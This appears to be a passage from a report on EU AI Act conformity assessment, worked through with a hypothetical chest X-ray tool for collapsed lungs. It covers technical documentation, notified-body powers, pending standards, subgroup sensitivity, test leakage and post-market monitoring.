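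Adding training data can sometimes improve performance for the weaker group. *FairGen* (2026) added artificial images to the training data. In one comparison, the AUROC for men, the weaker group, rose from 0.71 to 0.74, which accounted for most of the narrowing of the gap between men and women. But adding data does not reliably help. In experiments with intensive care records, *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (2026) found no significant relationship between the number of samples added from a group and the change in that group's AUROC.

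A lower score in the better group isn't always a loss, either. Suppose the provider retrains the lung tool to ignore drains, and it then finds 93% of drained cases and 92% of undrained ones. Sensitivity for drained patients has dropped by six points, but their doctors already know about the collapsed lung. With fewer of their X-rays at the front of the queue, radiologists also reach untreated patients sooner. The same drop would be much harder to justify if the two groups were men and women, who need the tool equally.

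## Writing up the evidence and judging it

The lung tool's provider now has results from a sealed test, a corruption test and four new hospitals, as well as a breakdown by group. The results are mixed. The provider has to put all of them into one file, and somebody has to decide from that file whether the tool may go on sale.

### The technical file

Annex IV of the AI Act lists what the technical documentation must contain. Point 2 covers how the provider built and tested the system, and item (g) of that point asks for:

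- the validation and testing procedures, with the main characteristics of the data
- the metrics for accuracy, robustness and the other requirements, and for potentially discriminatory effects
- the test logs
- all test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible

The word "all" matters most, because it means a provider can't file only the report on a third attempt that passed by luck. Read literally, the item also covers every report on validation data, and there may be hundreds. For those, a complete log is probably enough, as long as the provider writes a full report on every run that used sealed data.

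If the provider controls both documents, the dates are weak evidence that the pass mark came before the result, since the provider could write the plan afterwards and backdate it. A simple remedy is to email a hash of the signed plan to the notified body or a hospital before the test. The annex doesn't specify who counts as responsible. For the lung tool, the person who ran the test and the person who can stop the release should probably both sign.

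The report should give counts as well as percentages, because a reader can recalculate the confidence interval from "360 of 400" but not from "90%". It should also give the software version, the alarm threshold, every excluded image and why it was excluded, and any departure from the plan.

Other parts of Annex IV help the assessor check the test. Point 2(d) requires the provider to describe where the training data came from and how they were selected, so the assessor can look for overlaps with the test data. Point 7 requires a list of the harmonised standards the provider applied or, if it applied none, a description of how it met the requirements. A medical device needs only one file for both the AI Act and the medical device rules. The provider must keep the AI Act documentation for ten years after the product goes on the market.

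### The instructions for use

Hospitals rely on the instructions for use because they don't normally see the technical file. Article 13 requires the instructions to state the accuracy and robustness that the provider tested and that users can expect, along with known circumstances that could change either. Where appropriate, the instructions also cover performance for particular groups and specifications for the input data.

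The lung tool's provider could correctly report "sensitivity 90%, specificity 95%" and still badly mislead a hospital that planned to use the tool in its emergency department, because few patients there have a chest drain yet. Better instructions would state that the tool found only 84 of 120 untreated collapses, and 14 of 40 when the untreated patient was in bed. They would also give the share of alarms that are true at several rates of disease, and the lowest dose at which the tool passed its noise test.

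### Who checks the file

Under Annex VI of the Act, the provider verifies its own quality management system, examines its own documentation against the requirements, and confirms that development and monitoring match what the documentation describes. Nobody outside the company has to see this documentation before the system goes on sale. Most Annex III systems, including CV-sorting and exam-scoring software, follow this procedure.

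The deterrent is that authorities can later ask for the file. Owotogbe and colleagues note that breaches of a provider's obligations can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A provider that assesses its own system should assign the assessment to someone who did not build the system and has the authority to stop its release.

Annex VII brings in a notified body. It applies in full mainly to biometric systems, such as face recognition, whose providers have not applied harmonised standards. The European Commission's *Annex VII* page sets out what the notified body can do with the test evidence:

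| Point | Power | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | Full access to the training, validation and testing data, remotely where appropriate | Relevant, and necessary for the body's tasks |
| 4.4 | Require more evidence or further tests from the provider | Needed for a proper assessment |
| 4.4 | Run adequate tests itself | The provider's tests do not satisfy the body |
| 4.5 | Access to the training and trained models, including relevant parameters | All other reasonable means have proved insufficient, and the body gives reasons for its request |

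Making access to the model a last resort is partly a concession to trade secrets, but it limits the assessor little when the question is whether a test was sound. Owotogbe and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. Black-box access only lets an auditor query the system, white-box access includes its weights and internal calculations, and outside-the-box access covers code, data, documentation and internal test results. The patient lists would reveal the leak of 150 patients in the lung tool's test set, which an assessor could miss even after months of studying the network's weights.

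A notified body will find it hard to use its power to run tests, because it needs suitable X-rays with reliable diagnoses and has no patients of its own. Unless it has an arrangement with hospitals, it will probably have to ask the provider to get more data.

Annex VII also requires the provider to declare in writing that it has not lodged the same application with another notified body. This stops a provider from applying to several bodies at once and choosing the most lenient. On a literal reading, it also stops a provider that one body has refused from taking the unchanged application to another.

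The lung tool instead goes through the assessment in the medical device regulation, where the notified body also checks the AI Act's requirements. This still applies after July 2026, when the European Union amended the AI Act and the regulations on civil aviation and machinery, because it did not amend the medical device regulation. The 2024 text of Article 43 also gave notified bodies in such product assessments the powers in points 4.3 to 4.5, so the provider should prepare its data and logs for inspection.

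### Where the standards stand

A provider would find demonstrating conformity much easier if it could follow an official standard. The European Commission says that a system that complies with harmonised standards cited in the EU's Official Journal has a "presumption of conformity", so public authorities must prove that it does not conform. According to the Commission's request for the standards, the presumption applies only to requirements that the cited standards, or the cited parts of them, cover.

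The only such standard so far is EN 18286, on quality management systems. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and a Commission decision gave it legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. It changes rather little for test evidence, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced that "This standard changes everything." The standard supports Article 17, which deals with how a provider organises its work. An auditor could use it to check whether the provider has a procedure for controlling its tests, but not whether a sensitivity of 0.85 is enough.

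The standards for accuracy and robustness are further behind. The two subjects originally shared one draft, prEN 18229-2, which the German standards body DIN lists in its *AI trustworthiness framework* as a project begun in May 2025. That number now belongs to a draft on transparency, according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*. On 4 August 2026 accuracy became a separate project, Part 4, and robustness became Part 5 (DIN). AESIA's December 2025 guide refers to prEN 18229-2 for both subjects, so a provider that copies the reference into its file will cite the wrong draft.

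The standards bodies had already missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament. EN 18286 took about a year to go from public enquiry, when national members vote and comment, to legal effect. At that pace, Parts 4 and 5 would have to reach public enquiry by about December 2026 to be ready when the rules for Annex III systems apply. For products such as the lung tool, reaching it by August 2027 would be early enough.

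To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 to skip the final vote on delayed AI standards if the enquiry is positive. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that they then leave comments from the enquiry for the next version. If the decision covers Parts 4 and 5, their first editions may contain faults already pointed out in the enquiry.

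The work on standards is also hard for outsiders to follow. On 27 November 2026, the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more transparency in how the standards bodies develop AI standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

For now, no provider can claim a presumption of conformity for accuracy or robustness, so each has to use its own tests to show that its system complies. The gap also means that manufacturers cannot, for now, use the option in some product laws to avoid a notified body.

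### Two substitutes for a standard

Until the standards arrive, a provider can borrow a method from the non-binding guide by AESIA, which divides an assessment of robustness into six steps:

1. Set the robustness objectives and the metrics that measure them.
2. Plan the experiments, which may use statistics, formal proof, practical trials or a mixture.
3. Run them as planned, and record the results and the data sets.
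4. Compare the results with the metrics from the first step.
5. Interpret each result together with the others, including how they change over time.
6. Decide whether the system is robust enough. If it isn't, return to the step that can fix the problem and repeat.

AESIA applies the steps to its example of the employee promotion system. The design team sets thresholds for four properties, such as stability and sensitivity to changes in the inputs, and creates a separate validation set for each. The team stores every experiment in version control alongside its model. For the analysis, it uses the AUROC and "lift", a measure of how many more correct candidates appear near the top of a ranking than in a random selection.

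In the sixth step, AESIA's guide tells providers to repeat the loop until they reach the robustness goal. The permitted fixes include rethinking the experiments and changing how they collect the data. This is normal engineering during development, but providers should use only validation data in the loop and keep the sealed set out of it. The guide doesn't give this warning at that step.

Owotogbe and colleagues approached the problem from the auditor's perspective. They screened 2,890 records, kept 74 studies and extracted 43 requirements for a robustness audit. They then surveyed 128 practitioners, who each rated all 43 requirements, and 81.2% of the 5,504 ratings were "agree" or "strongly agree". They classed 41 requirements as "strongly supported" and the other two as "supported".

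A survey in which every item passes doesn't help much in setting priorities. Few people would disagree, for instance, that an audit should document its limits, even if they have never done so themselves. The literature search also accepted only papers that mentioned both practitioners and interviews or surveys, which probably excluded much technical work. The most useful result may be the 44th requirement, which came from the practitioners' comments and covers components that somebody else controls. The lung tool, for example, depends on the image-processing software in each X-ray machine, and the tool's provider may never hear about an update to that software.

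A provider can use such a list to check that its file has no gaps, but not to judge whether the results are good enough.

### Can a general standard settle what is enough?

Tamponi and colleagues ask "robustness of what" and "robustness to what", the two questions that shaped the lung tool's claim. They doubt that one general standard could answer them. They want a general standard to set common principles and domain-specific standards to identify the relevant risks and suitable tests, with a shared repository to collect new methods as people try them out.

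The JRC, the European Commission's in-house research service, prefers a small number of "horizontal" requirements that apply in every sector. The practical case for this is strong. The committee responsible for European AI standards already had 35 documents under development in July 2026, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities. The same experts seem unlikely to also produce standards for chest X-rays, exam scoring and credit before 2028. Sector-specific standards would also require companies that sell in several sectors to follow several sets of rules.

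A general standard could require a pass mark fixed in advance, different patients in the training and test sets, a confidence interval for every score and a log of every run. None of these requirements depends on medicine, and many weak files would fail on them alone.

A general standard could not specify that an assessor should look for chest drains. A radiologist found that problem because radiologists know how doctors treat a collapsed lung. A general standard also could not specify how many missed cases a hospital can tolerate. The committee is also drafting prEN 18281, on evaluation methods for computer vision, but a standard organised by technology has the same limit. Systems that analyse X-rays and systems that analyse photographs of wheat can use the same formula for sensitivity, but not the same pass mark.

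The two positions differ most over what happens when a standard leaves such questions open. If a future standard only requires the provider to choose and justify a pass mark, a provider that chose 0.60 and wrote two pages of justification might enjoy a presumption of conformity, and an authority would have to prove that 0.60 is too low. This is the best argument for Tamponi and colleagues' domain layer, at least for uses where errors can kill. A less burdensome safeguard would be to limit the presumption to the procedure and leave the pass mark open to challenge.

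It isn't clear whether the drafts will include a method for adapting general requirements to particular domains. According to DIN, the old joint draft was to contain both the requirements and such a method. The scope of the new accuracy part, as published on StandICT.eu, mentions requirements and guidance that are "not specific to any particular sector" but no such method. Both abstracts are only a few lines long, so the full text may well still include it.

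### The lung tool's file, question by question

Suppose an assessor receives the file for the hypothetical lung tool. The provider states that the tool's intended purpose is to sort adults' chest X-rays in hospitals, but doesn't name any hospitals. The provider requires the whole confidence interval for sensitivity to lie above 0.85 and the whole interval for specificity to lie above 0.90.

| Question | What the file contains | Answer |
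|---|---|---|
| Did the pass marks come first? | A signed plan, and a hash that a hospital received before the test | Yes |
| Do the test data match the conditions of use? | No count of test images from the machine model that takes 15% of current X-rays | Not shown |
| Are the patients separate from those in development? | A comparison of patient lists by the hospitals, with no overlap | Yes |
| How often did anyone use the sealed set? | An access log with one run | Once |
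| Does the tool pass at the three original hospitals? | 360 of 400 cases found, and 3,420 of 3,600 other X-rays left unflagged | Yes |
| Does it withstand known faults? | Failure at 60% of the usual dose and below | No |
| Does it work at new hospitals? | 342 of 400 cases found, but only 72 of 100 at hospital D | No |
| Does it work for the patients who need it? | 84 of 120 found among patients without a chest drain | No |

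The first five rows describe careful work. A less thorough provider would have stopped after the fifth and submitted a file with a single, very good result. An assessor should ask every provider for the tests in the last three rows, because otherwise only honest providers will run them and report failures.

The assessor can ask for more tests, accept a narrower intended purpose or refuse. The assessor should ask for more tests where the evidence is missing or unclear. The provider can count the images from the new machine in an afternoon. The result for badly positioned images is unclear, so the provider needs to test more of them.

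Testing more patients without a drain would most likely confirm that sensitivity is too low for this group, because the whole interval is already below the pass mark.

### Whether a narrower purpose would help

The provider could limit the tool to the three original hospitals. This would remove hospital D from the file, but the untreated patients would remain, because the tool misses them at the original hospitals too.

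It could also exclude bedridden patients. Among standing patients, the tool found 288 of 300 cases (96%), but only 70 of 80 (87.5%) among those without a drain, with an interval from 78% to 93%. The true sensitivity for patients without a drain may be above 85%, but the provider hasn't shown that it is. If it is 87.5%, the test would need about 1,530 cases for an 80% chance of passing, according to the formula for the number of cases. The three hospitals see about 120 standing, untreated patients with a collapsed lung a year, so the test would take more than 12 years.

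Setting a minimum dose would deal with the noise, but on present evidence the minimum would have to be 80% of the usual dose, which would exclude a quarter of the hospitals' X-rays. The tool clearly passes only if it is restricted to patients who already have a drain, among whom it found 276 of 280 cases, but nobody would buy it with that restriction.

The provider has a serious reply, because it derived its pass mark from a limit of three dangerous delays per hospital per year. Each hospital sees about 60 untreated cases a year. The tool misses 18 of them, and one in ten of the missed cases waits dangerously long. That makes about 1.8 dangerous delays a year, comfortably within the limit.

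This reply is weak because the clinical advisers accepted three delays when they believed there would otherwise be 20. The 20 included patients with a drain, who are in little danger while an image waits. Excluding them, there would be about six delays without the tool, and it prevents about four of those. The advisers might accept this as well, since four fewer dangerous delays is a benefit. But nobody has asked them, and Article 9(8) doesn't allow the provider to replace its pass mark after seeing the result. The advisers would also want to know that 26 of the 36 untreated patients the tool missed were in bed, and probably sicker than the rest.

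The assessor should refuse the certificate. Under Annex VII, a notified body that refuses must give detailed reasons. If the fault lies in the training data, the body must also explain what is wrong with those data, and the provider must retrain the system before applying again. The training data could well be at fault here. If most training images of a collapsed lung also showed a drain, the network could easily have learned to detect the drain instead of the collapse.

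After the refusal, the provider can label the drains in its training data, retrain the tool, and write down a separate pass mark for untreated patients before the next test. If the mark stays at 0.85 and the new version really finds 90% of untreated cases, a test with about 363 of them would give it an 80% chance of passing. The three hospitals would need two years to supply that many, while nine hospitals of the same size could do it in eight months.

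### If the patient lists had overlapped

We change one row of the table so that the file has the leak of 150 patients from the training data. We ignore the drains for now.

The case for refusing is weaker here, because the result for the other 250 patients does not show whether the tool reaches 85%. The main problem is the test, so the assessor should ask for another one.

The provider would like to replace only the 150 patients, which takes three months. To pass, the tool must find 354 of 400 patients. It has already found 213 of the other 250, so it would have to find 141 of the 150 replacements. A tool with a true sensitivity of 0.90 would do that only about 6% of the time. The shortcut also lets the provider decide whether to continue after seeing most of the result.

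A completely new set of 400 cases is better, although it takes eight months. If the developers saw the first score, a cautious assessor would count the spoiled test as the first of two attempts and halve the error rate allowed for each. This raises the number of cases the tool must find from 354 to 357.

The assessor should also ask how the overlap happened. If the provider never compared the lists, other tests in the file may have the same fault. EN 18286 is useful here because a missing check is a failure of quality management, regardless of the tool's real sensitivity.

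### When the evidence expires

Suppose a retrained version passes and goes on sale. Its test results describe that version under those conditions, and both will change.

Under Annex VII, a provider must tell the notified body about any change that could affect compliance or the intended purpose. The body then decides whether the change needs a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate. Annex IV also lets the provider describe planned changes in the original file, together with their tests, which can save a new assessment later. How much of the old evidence survives depends on the change:

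| Change | What happens to the evidence |
|---|---|
| Retraining | The old scores no longer apply, and the provider needs a fresh test |
| Alarm threshold moved from 0.5 to 0.4 | The provider can recalculate the results from stored scores, if it chose 0.4 without looking at them |
| Conversion to hardware with lower numerical precision | A rerun on the same images shows whether any answers change |
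| New image processing at a hospital | The tool is the same, but the test no longer covers its inputs |

Even a simple conversion can change the tool's answers. AESIA points out that compilers, the programs that translate code for a machine, can rearrange calculations or change how they round. A score of 0.5001 may then become 0.4999, so the tool would not flag the image.

Conditions can also change while the software stays the same. Article 72 therefore requires providers to collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its lifetime, following a plan that forms part of the technical file. The lung tool is unusually easy to monitor because radiologists still read every image, so the provider can compare their reports with the tool's flags and count the cases it missed. If patients were sent home on a tool's result alone, there would be no radiologist's report to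 compare it with.

About 150 patients with a collapsed lung arrive at the three hospitals every quarter. The provider could investigate whenever the tool finds fewer than 128 (just over 85%) of them. If the tool's true sensitivity is still 0.90, this rule would trigger a false alert in about 2.6% of quarters. If sensitivity has fallen to 0.80, the provider would have about a 94% chance of noticing within one quarter. If it has fallen only to 0.85, the chance would be about 50% each quarter.

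The provider should count untreated patients separately, though there are only about 45 of them a quarter. It also has to expect some false alerts, because even a tool that never gets worse has about a 40% chance of triggering at least one over five years. An alert should therefore start an investigation, in which radiologists check a fresh sample of images and the provider asks the hospitals what has changed.

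The share of X-rays that the tool flags gives an earlier warning because it can be measured without diagnoses. At the original hospitals, it should be about 13.5%. If a new machine halves every score, the share will fall sharply within days. It won't change if doctors begin to count smaller collapses as cases, so the provider still needs the quarterly comparison with radiologists' reports.

A notified body that has issued a certificate under Annex VII periodically audits the provider's quality management system and may retest the AI system during those audits. AESIA recommends giving users dashboards that show the system's robustness metrics. If the provider can't restore the performance it promised, AESIA wants it to correct the documentation and notify those users. For the lung tool, that message should reach the radiologists before the next night shift, because they may have grown used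 to leaving unflagged images until morning.
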